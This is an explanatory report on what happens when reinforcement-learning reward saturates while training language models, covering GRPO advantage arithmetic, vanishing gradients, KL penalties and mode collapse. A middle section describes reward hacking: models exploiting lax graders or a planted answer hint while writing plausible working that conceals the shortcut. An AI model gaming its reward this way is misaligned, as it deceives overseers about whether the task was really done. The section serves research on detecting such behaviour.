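# What happens to learning when reward becomes trivially easy to maximize

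## How reward trains a model, and what it means for reward to saturate

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers developed the method on games and control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Since 2019 they have also applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text.

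Training with reward improves a model by comparing the scores of its attempts and shifting it toward the better ones. When nearly every attempt earns the top score, a state called reward saturation, comparing them provides little information for further learning. Saturation can occur because the model has mastered its task, but it can also have less favorable causes. Researchers disagree about what happens to a model that keeps training in this state.

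### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose we ask a language model "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" The right answer is 24. At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the model may work through the same question differently each time. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the question to the final answer.

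The trainer draws eight rollouts. Six factor 360 correctly and end in 24. One multiplies the exponents without first adding one to each and ends in 6, and another contains a multiplication error and ends in 20. A checking program compares each final answer with 24 and gives the six correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other two 0. The *success rate*, p, is the probability that a rollout on this problem earns full reward. These eight rollouts give a coarse estimate of p, about 6/8.

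A reward of 1 means little by itself. On a problem the model usually fails it marks a rare find, and on a problem the model nearly always solves it marks business as usual. The trainer therefore subtracts a *baseline*, the reward to expect on that problem, which here is the group's average of 0.75. What remains is the *advantage*: +0.25 for each correct rollout and −0.75 for each wrong one. Then comes the update:

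$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the question, y for the rollout, A for its advantage and π for the policy. The term after A is the direction to move the weights to make that rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and the size of the advantage helps determine how far they move. This is called a *policy gradient*. Lambert (2025) derives the main algorithms from this form in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and notes that subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

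### Where the baseline and the reward come from

An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a second large network that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which uses the average of the group as above and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

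For eight rollouts with rewards of 0 or 1, the formula gives these advantages:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | (none) |

The last row is a *zero-variance group*. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward-based update. The same thing happens when all eight rollouts fail. *RePO* (2025) lists tasks that are too easy, tasks that are too hard, and a policy whose outputs have lost their variety as causes of zero-variance groups. A zero-variance group therefore does not by itself prove that reward has saturated.

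Whether the learning signal is exactly zero also depends on the algorithm. Some trainers give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, without subtracting a baseline. Training on eight correct rollouts then still pushes the weights toward making each one more likely. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme as one of its comparison methods, so results on saturated problems from different experiments do not always reflect the same mechanism.

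Because a program checks the answers, the example is a case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In RLVR, the reward function checks whether a response matches an answer or satisfies a constraint, and gives a fixed reward if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward model instead. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against the model's scores. Those scores fall on a continuous scale, so eight responses will hardly ever tie exactly. A fixed maximum reward that many rollouts can reach at once is mostly a feature of RLVR.

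A learned judge has its own weakness: a policy that pushes hard enough will find responses that score well and that people dislike. RLHF trainers guard against this with a *reference model*, a fixed earlier copy of the policy, and a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from it. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The quantity to maximize becomes

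$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. With the move to RLVR, Lambert reports, many trainers switched the penalty off entirely, and Chen and colleagues set it to zero. The choice matters once reward saturates. In a run that keeps the penalty, a zero-variance group can still produce an update, one that pulls the policy back toward the reference model. With GRPO and no penalty, the group produces nothing.

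### Measuring variety

*Policy entropy* measures how spread out the policy's choices are. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose the policy has two ways to start the divisor problem, factoring 360 or listing its divisors one by one. If it picks each half the time, the entropy is 0.69. If it factors 99 times in 100, the entropy is 0.056, about a twelfth as much. At zero entropy, it would use the same method every time. A group of eight rollouts almost always includes both methods under the 50/50 policy, but under the 99/1 policy only about one group in thirteen includes listing. In the other groups, the trainer cannot reinforce listing because no rollout uses it.

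Entropy also counts differences that don't matter, such as eight wordings of the same factorization. For problems with checkable answers, researchers often use *pass@k* instead, which is the probability that at least one of k rollouts solves the problem. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, even a low success rate can give a high pass@k. For example, a problem with a success rate of 1/8 has a pass@64 above 99.9%.

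Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions because pass@64 gives nearly full credit for problems the model solves only occasionally. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, which a model solves 50% and 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@64 is 98%. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 95% but lowers it on the harder one to 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 48%, which looks like excellent progress. But pass@64 falls to 53%, because the model now rarely solves the harder problem even in 64 attempts.

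Real training runs show the same pattern in milder form. Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its pass@1 rose from 64.5% to 77.5%, but its pass@64 fell from 94.0% to 91.0%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider gap for a 32-billion-parameter model on the Minerva benchmark, where the model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before training than after it. Pass@k does not always fall, however. *Table-R1* (2025), which tested models on questions about tables, reports that pass@k rose after RLVR at every k measured, but the largest k was 32.

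Pass@k is also flawed, because a model given enough attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. An average can hide gains and losses on individual problems, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also counting the problems that the original model solved but the trained model does not.

### When the reward stops varying

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) call a problem saturated when a model's success rate on it is close to 1, and derive that the reward-based gradient vanishes as that rate approaches 1. Before training, they gave a small 1.5-billion-parameter model each of the 7,500 training questions in the MATH dataset 128 times. The model solved 2,455 questions every time and another 2,147 at least 121 times, so about three fifths of the training set was already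 saturated by their cutoff.

Saturation also builds up during a run, and the average reward can hide it. Chen and colleagues trained a model for twenty passes through the same dataset, and the share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Most problems were therefore at or near the maximum reward by the end, although the average success rate was only 77%.

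Suppose all eight rollouts on the divisor problem now earn full reward. Ideally, this is because the model has learned to factor a number and apply the rule, in which case it will also correctly answer that 500 has 12 divisors.

Alternatively, the model may be getting full reward without having learned to count divisors. It may have seen 360 and 24 together so often that it returns the answer from memory and still fails on 500. The grader may also accept wrong answers. A program that searches the response for "24" will pass a rollout that lists the divisors and miscounts them, because 24 is a divisor of 360. A milder effect occurs in many ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the early gains in RLVR to models learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it.

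The remaining possibility is a *shortcut*, a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) deliberately created one by disguising the correct answer as a problem ID in the question. Training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy did not improve, and the model could still write out plausible working that never mentioned the ID. They group lax checkers, leaked hints and guessable multiple-choice answers together as sources of "reward hacking", and these categories do overlap, since many shortcuts exploit a lax grader. They are still worth distinguishing, because a lax grader rewards sloppy work the model was already producing, whereas a shortcut is something the model has to learn.

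All of these look the same on a plot of training reward, where the line rises and then flattens. Testing on problems outside the training set can separate mastery from the alternatives, but it does not show which alternative is at work. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on such held-out problems against progress in training reward, so that a healthy run follows the diagonal and a suspect one falls below it. The paper interprets a curve below the diagonal as a sign of hacking, but plain overfitting produces the same shape. In the experiment of Chen and colleagues, which had no planted loophole, training success rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass through the data while held-out accuracy stayed at about 72%. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar mismatch.

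Testing a suspected cause requires interfering with it. Wang and colleagues replace the hint with a wrong one and check whether the model still gets the problem right. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying cheating, records a second score for whether the work was really done. When cheating set in, that true score leveled off in two models and dropped in two others, so watching only for a drop in quality would have missed half of these cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes more generally that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

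Even the held-out test may be unreliable if its questions were in the text a model first learned from. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, the model can then get better at returning an answer without getting better at new problems. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note that even spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B far more than those of the OLMo2 and Llama3 models. Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is popular in this literature, and a result that rests on it alone deserves some suspicion.

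### Four effects, and what could count as evidence

Researchers have linked saturation to four problems. Updates shrink because tied rewards give no basis for favoring one output over another. Outputs become less varied, either through *entropy collapse*, in which policy entropy falls to near zero during training, or through *mode collapse*, in which outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though others are as good. Exploration stalls, so rollouts stop finding approaches the policy does not already favor. The network may also lose *plasticity*, its ability to learn new things after earlier training.

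The four effects often grouped together as "collapse" are distinct, and one can occur without the others. For example, a policy could settle on a single method while it still fails half its problems. Saturation may also be the result of an effect rather than its cause. *RePO* describes lost variety as one reason that rewards tie. Whether saturation causes each effect therefore needs to be tested separately.

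Different kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A theorem shows what must happen if its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold in a real run. An experiment that changes one thing, such as removing the saturated problems, can show a cause, at least for the model and data involved. Chen and colleagues caution that theirs covers only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. Measurements taken during a run and comparisons of released models show which changes occur together, but much else differs too. A case report shows that something can happen, without showing how common it is. For example, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book of failed runs, describes a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

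## Theory: why updates shrink as success becomes certain

With a pass/fail reward, most of the theory follows from one short calculation. The reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average of r² is also p, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. It depends only on the success rate, so the reward would not vary across eight correct rollouts even if they used eight different methods. *TRCA* (2026) makes the same point about groups of rollouts that all fail.

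### From variance to gradient

The expected reward on a problem is p itself, so the trainer is trying to follow the gradient of p. Let s₊ be the average, over correct rollouts, of the weight change that makes a rollout more likely, and s₋ the same average over wrong ones. A fraction p of rollouts have an advantage of 1 − p, and the remaining 1 − p have an advantage of −p. Adding up the two contributions gives

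$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

The gradient is the reward variance times the contrast between right and wrong answers. For a given contrast, the gradient from a problem with a 99% success rate is therefore about 1/25 the size of the gradient from a problem with a 50% success rate.

Many rewards are graded rather than pass/fail, and a more general result covers those. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for any input x,

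$$\|\nabla V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3}$$

where V is the expected reward, L the length of the output in tokens, and γ a measure of how strongly the network's raw scores respond to a change in its weights. The theorem assumes that the network turns those scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. It concerns the exact expected gradient for one input, not the noisy estimate from a handful of rollouts.

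This is an upper bound, and it is loose for pass/fail rewards. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the bound by a factor of three, but by the exact formula above, the gradient falls by a factor of 25. The theorem is valuable because it is general. The bound also doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient also vanishes when every answer is equally bad.

### How often a whole group agrees

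A real trainer never sees p. It sees a group of G rollouts, and the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight:

| Success rate p | Reward variance | Chance of a zero-variance group | Chance of exactly seven successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 92% | 7% |

Larger groups help less than one might hope. At a 99% success rate, even 64 rollouts all succeed about 53% of the time.

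In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would have zero variance, close to the 43% they found by drawing groups from the recorded rollouts. With groups of 64, the figure was still 17%. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems on every recorded attempt and had never solved another 4.0%.

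They also simulated training on 6,000 problems, using a single adjustable number to represent the policy on each one. The share of zero-variance groups rose toward one as the simulated policies mastered their problems, and the formula predicted that share almost perfectly at each step. This match suggests the arithmetic is right, but the simulation used the same assumptions as the formula and included no language model.

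### Seven successes and one failure

At a 99% success rate, nearly every group that produces an update has seven successes and one failure. The average reward in such a group is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √7/8, or about 0.33. Subtracting the average leaves +0.125 for each success and −0.875 for the failure. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which roughly triples both, to +0.38 and −2.65. The failure's advantage becomes more negative as the group grows. A single failure among G rollouts gets −√(G − 1), which is −7.9 in a group of 64.

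The failure may be an accident. Suppose seven rollouts on the divisor problem answer 24, while the eighth also counts correctly but hits the length limit one line before the answer. The trainer strongly penalizes everything in that rollout, including the correct factorization.

It is easy to overstate this, though. Verma describes GRPO as giving nearly decided problems larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the lone failure, but not of the group. Bay and Yearick proved that the whole GRPO update for a group with k successes is

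$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where the bars mark averages over the sampled rollouts. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation, the same number GRPO divides by. It is 0.33 for a seven-to-one group and 0.5 for an even split, so for equal contrasts the contested problem still gets the larger update. What does get worse near saturation is the quality of the contrast, because one side of it is now an average over a single rollout.

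Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known criticism of the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They point out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages across a whole batch, which scales every problem alike, whereas GRPO normalizes within each problem, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard ones. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the average but skips the division. It also removes a separate division by response length, which weakens the penalty for long wrong answers by spreading it over more tokens.

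Without the division by the standard deviation, the factor in front of the contrast is the group's variance, which is 0.11 for the seven-to-one group and 0.25 for an even split. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a practical reason to drop the division, which is that dividing by a very small standard deviation can make gradients unstable.

In experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that Dr. GRPO kept responses from growing excessively long and made wrong answers considerably shorter, without reducing accuracy. But these results mostly concern length, and the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

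Dividing by the standard deviation also has some merit. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. The extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard problems is also smaller in practice than in the large-group formulas. With very large groups, 24.7% of GRPO's total gradient would come from Big-Math problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 13.9% for Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the simulated shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, because so many groups at the extremes had identical rewards and contributed no gradient.

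Measurements from language-model training are consistent with this. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight, hard problems produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run and easy ones on 5.26. When they did, the scaling from the division differed by only about 17% between the two. How often a group has any variance seems to matter much more than the rescaling.

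### What still moves the weights

A KL penalty can still change the weights when every advantage is zero, because it pulls the policy back toward the reference model. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) splits the GRPO gradient into a reward term and a KL term, and the advantages appear only in the reward term. The pull is therefore just as strong when all eight rollouts succeed, and it is zero only if the policy hasn't moved away from the reference model.

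An entropy bonus, which some trainers add to keep the policy's choices spread out, also has a gradient that depends on the policy's probabilities and not on whether the answers were right. On a saturated problem, the gradient therefore comes only from these side terms, however small their coefficients. The training experiments later in the report measure how much these terms affect learning.

Whether updates shrink also depends on where the trainer puts the KL penalty. *ARES* (2025) compares adding it as a separate term with subtracting it from each rollout's reward. With subtraction, eight correct rollouts no longer get equal rewards, because each has drifted from the reference model by a slightly different amount. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation, it inflates those slight differences to full-sized advantages, and the policy gets a large update that has nothing to do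 with the task.

A KL penalty also changes where training stops. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that, for tasks without outside randomness, the best policy under a penalty is one where reward minus the penalty for drifting is equal for every rollout. Wrong answers keep some probability under this policy, because eliminating them entirely would raise the penalty more than the reward.

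Liu and colleagues explain why many RLVR trainers leave the penalty out. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so the policy has to keep producing similar text. A program that compares answers works equally well on any text. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the same reason for the penalty in RLHF and likewise sets it to zero. The argument is sound for a strict checker but much less convincing for a lax one, because a policy that changes enough may find wrong answers that pass.

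### All right and all wrong

The arithmetic is the same for eight successes as for eight failures, and p(1 − p) is the same at 1% as at 99%. At a 99% success rate, there is almost nothing left to gain on that problem, so the gradient should be small, as it should be near any maximum. At 1%, there is a lot left to gain, but the trainer usually has no successful attempt to learn from.

Razin and colleagues were mostly concerned with why models fail to learn from inputs unlike anything in their earlier training. Their theorem explains how a model can get stuck when all its likely outputs for an input earn about the same low reward. They found many such inputs in three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a benchmark for training language models with rewards, and reinforcement learning raised the reward on those inputs only slightly.

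Poor exploration could also have caused that, so they built small classification tasks where they could compute the expected gradient exactly by checking the reward of every label. Reinforcement learning still failed to raise the reward in reasonable time on inputs with little reward variation, while supervised training on the correct labels quickly reached the maximum. Their language models were small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

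The two kinds of zero-variance group also tend to appear at different times. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, describe all-failure groups as a problem early in training, when the policy gets most things wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 35% of problems had no correct rollout in their runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. If training goes well, all-success groups later outnumber all-failure groups. The total share of zero-variance groups could stay flat while the model goes from failing a third of its problems to mastering a third, so it makes sense to count the two kinds separately.

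### Maximizing log p instead of p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes MaxRL, a way to learn faster from rare successes by maximizing the logarithm of the success rate p instead of p itself. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem's gradient is multiplied by 100 when its success rate is 1% and by about 1.01 when it is 99%.

The logarithm also has a neat connection to pass@k:

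$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the k = 1 term. The later terms reward the policy for solving a problem at least once in many tries, which matters when successes are rare. When the first try nearly always succeeds, these terms add almost nothing.

In practice, MaxRL divides each advantage by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.14 and the failure gets −1, compared with −2.65 under GRPO. If all eight succeed, every advantage is still zero. A finite group also limits the boost on hard problems, because training can't reinforce a success that was never sampled. With eight rollouts, the multiplier at a 1% success rate is about 7, not 100.

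The simplest possible policy makes the difference between the objectives concrete. Let one number θ set the success rate through the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, and let θ follow the exact gradient at a fixed learning rate. One can then solve for the training time:

| Objective | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize p | 108 | 108 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 20 | 20 |
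| Maximize log p | 5.6 | 103 |

A higher learning rate would shorten every time in the table, so the useful comparison is across each row. Taking the logarithm makes learning far faster when success is rare but barely speeds up the approach to certainty. Razin and colleagues proved a related result for linear models on a simplified classification task. The time reinforcement learning needs to correct a misclassified example grows at least as fast as one over the reward variance, while the time for supervised training, which maximizes log p, grows only logarithmically.

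GRPO's row is symmetric because its multiplier, 1/√(p(1 − p)), rises as p approaches 0 or 1. The gradient still vanishes as success becomes certain, but more slowly than under the other two objectives. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this extra weight on very easy problems contributes to the loss of pass@k after training, but leave the question open.

Their experiments are consistent with the conjecture but do not settle it. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. It also improved pass@k over the original model in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO's performance declined relative to the original model at large k. But MaxRL differs from GRPO on hard problems as well as easy ones, and either difference could explain these results.

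### What the theory leaves out

These formulas treat one problem at a time, but a network uses the same weights for every problem, so an update from one can raise or lower the success rate on others. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on grade-school questions and nearly doubled its accuracy on much harder tests. Updates from other problems can also weaken a skill the model had mastered. The reward signal on the old problem then returns, provided the trainer has kept that problem in the training data. When the success rate falls from 99% to 90%, the share of groups of eight attempts with differing rewards rises from 8% to 57%.

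Update size also depends on the optimizer. Most trainers use Adam, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, so they keep moving for a while after the gradient reaches zero. Adam also divides by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. As Razin and colleagues note, this doesn't help a single saturated problem, whose contribution stays negligible beside the others in its batch. If every problem saturates together, however, Adam eventually scales the small remaining gradients back up, so the steps don't necessarily shrink with them.

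A group of eight successes produces exactly zero advantage in GRPO only because the baseline is the group's own average reward. If PPO's learned value function predicts 0.95, each success gets an advantage of +0.05 and the weights move. Chang and colleagues get a similar effect without a second network by mixing average rewards from earlier, similar problems into the baseline. Later experiments take up this and other methods of restoring the signal. Razin and colleagues proved that PPO's expected gradient still vanishes as the reward's variation does, at least at the start of each round of updates. The many small pushes toward success and the rare large push away from failure nearly cancel on average, but a training run takes a finite number of noisy steps, so the weights can still drift.

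## Theory: why training keeps one good answer and drops the others

Training tends to favor whichever right answer a policy already gives more often, even when all right answers earn the same reward. The success rate does not show this change because it counts all right answers together.

Suppose the policy is asked to "Name a prime number between 20 and 30." The correct answers are 23 and 29. The policy answers 23 with probability 0.4, 29 with probability 0.1, and 27, which is wrong, with probability 0.5. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the success rate p is 0.5.

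### How the likelier answer pulls ahead

A softmax policy keeps a score for each answer, called a logit, and an answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the logit of answer i changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(r_i - p)$$

which is the answer's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the trainer reinforces an answer each time it comes up, and 23 comes up four times as often as 29. At the start, the logit of 23 rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the logit of 29 at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The logarithm of the odds between them is the difference between their logits, so it grows at the rate

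$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_{23}}{\pi_{29}} = (\pi_{23}-\pi_{29})(1-p)$$

or 0.15 to begin with. The trainer never penalizes 29. It just reinforces 29 less often, and since the gap between the two probabilities is itself a factor in the formula, a lead tends to feed on itself. Research on entropy during training describes the same feedback as a covariance between an answer's probability and its advantage.

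The factor 1 − p slows the drift as the policy improves but never stops it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with this update the shortfall from the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, and cannot shrink faster. Their main proofs assume a single best action, but they say this assumption takes only a little extra work to relax. In the prime example, the error rate 1 − p eventually falls as 1/(2t). The log-odds then also grow at a rate of about 1/(2t), so their total growth is about half the logarithm of t, and the odds grow roughly as the square root of t.

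The equations for this small example have an exact solution:

| Success rate | Training time | Probability of 23 | Probability of 29 | Odds of 23 to 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 82% | 8.4% | 10 |
| 99% | 57 | 96% | 3.2% | 30 |
| 99.9% | 517 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 93 |

At the start, 57% of groups of eight rollouts include at least one 29. That share falls to 23% when the success rate reaches 99%, and to 8% at 99.9%. The logit of 29 rises throughout training, but its total increase can't exceed 0.29, while the logit of 23 grows without limit.

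The drift is faster before mastery than after it. The odds grow more than sevenfold in the first 57 units of time and only threefold in the next 460. So in this model, reward saturation slows the loss of variety rather than causing it.

The odds also depend on how the policy's mistakes are distributed. If the wrong half of its answers were spread over many numbers, each rare, the odds at a 99% success rate would be about 370 to 1 instead of 30 to 1. Any particular mistake would seldom be sampled, so training could do little to make each one less likely. It would have to raise the success rate by making the right answers more likely, mostly 23.

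Changing how the trainer scales advantages doesn't help. With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation and MaxRL's division by the success rate each multiply the updates to all three logits by a common factor. The policy follows the same path at a different speed and still reaches 99% with odds of 30 to 1.

Finite group size matters. In GRPO without a KL penalty, the drift comes entirely from groups with at least one failure. With a trainer that subtracts no baseline, the odds between two correct answers keep changing even once the policy always succeeds. The average change in the log-odds is then zero, but individual updates still move them randomly. These moves are large when the two answers are about equally likely and small when either dominates, so the policy spends most of its time strongly favoring one answer or the other.

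All of this assumes that each answer has its own adjustable number, whereas a language model's answers share weights.

### Whether the objective is to blame

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this concentration is a structural consequence of maximizing expected reward, and that poor exploration is at most a partial cause. Their theorem supports this claim for equally good answers. It gives the change in log-odds between two answers as the difference between their probability-times-advantage, which for equal rewards is exactly the drift derived above. The abstract instead describes log-odds that change in proportion to the difference in reward. Taken literally, that would mean no change for equal rewards, so 23 and 29 would stay at 4 to 1.

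They also say that the odds grow exponentially and that the collapse does not depend on the optimization algorithm. Both claims are too strong. When rewards are equal, the odds grow as a power of time. When rewards are unequal, exponential growth in the best answer's odds would make the shortfall in reward shrink exponentially, which the lower bound of Mei and colleagues rules out.

The rule in the abstract describes a real algorithm, the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step so that an answer's update no longer depends on how often the policy gives it. It maximizes the same expected reward, and with exact gradients it leaves the odds between 23 and 29 at 4 to 1. So the collapse comes from the ordinary gradient, although the objective allows it.

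*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when the reward is pass/fail and more than one answer is right, infinitely many policies are optimal. If 23 and 29 are both correct, always answering 23 earns the maximum reward, and so does always answering 29 or mixing the two in any proportion. Because these policies all have the same expected reward, the one that training reaches depends on the starting policy and how the algorithm updates it.

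Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the effect of frequency by dividing each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it, which they estimate from the group. If ten rollouts contain four 23s, one 29 and five 27s, each 23 earns 2.5, the 29 earns 10 and the 27s still earn nothing. With exact probabilities, the log-odds between the two primes change at a rate of −2(π₂₃ − π₂₉), which pulls their probabilities together until each is one half.

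This also restores the learning signal on a problem the model has mastered. Suppose seven rollouts answer 23 and one answers 29, and both answers are correct. Normally all eight would get the same reward, which gives GRPO no signal, but after the division each 23 gets 1.14 and the 29 gets 8.

One of their experiments distinguishes the drift from a failure to explore. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7, GRPO found both early in training but still ended up going to the one with 35 routes nearly 100% of the time, even with an entropy bonus. The modified version kept reaching both about equally often, although it also settled on a few routes to each.

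They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have a known set of valid answers, and measured how much of the set the model's samples covered:

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean formulas that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

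These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method because a program can tell when two answers are the same. On the earlier divisor problem, every correct rollout ends in 24, so counting final answers would give them all the same reward and would not help preserve listing as an alternative to factoring.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the causal-graph task, with the same minimum value for the estimated probabilities, coverage was 43.9% with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32, and 42.2% with groups of 64. The rarity bonus goes to any rare answer that passes the checker, including a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve undesirable behavior if the reward function doesn't penalize it enough.

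### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie among optimal policies. For a given β above zero, exactly one policy maximizes the expected reward minus the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

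If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between them for any β. With the starting policy as the reference and a small β, the best policy in the prime example answers 23 about 80% of the time and 29 about 20%, and almost never answers 27. As β goes to zero, the best policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed.

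Unequal rewards shift the odds between two correct answers, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. At a β of 0.01, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The factor is only 12 with *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, but more than 10⁴³ with a β of 0.001. A length penalty or a small formatting bonus could easily create a gap of that size.

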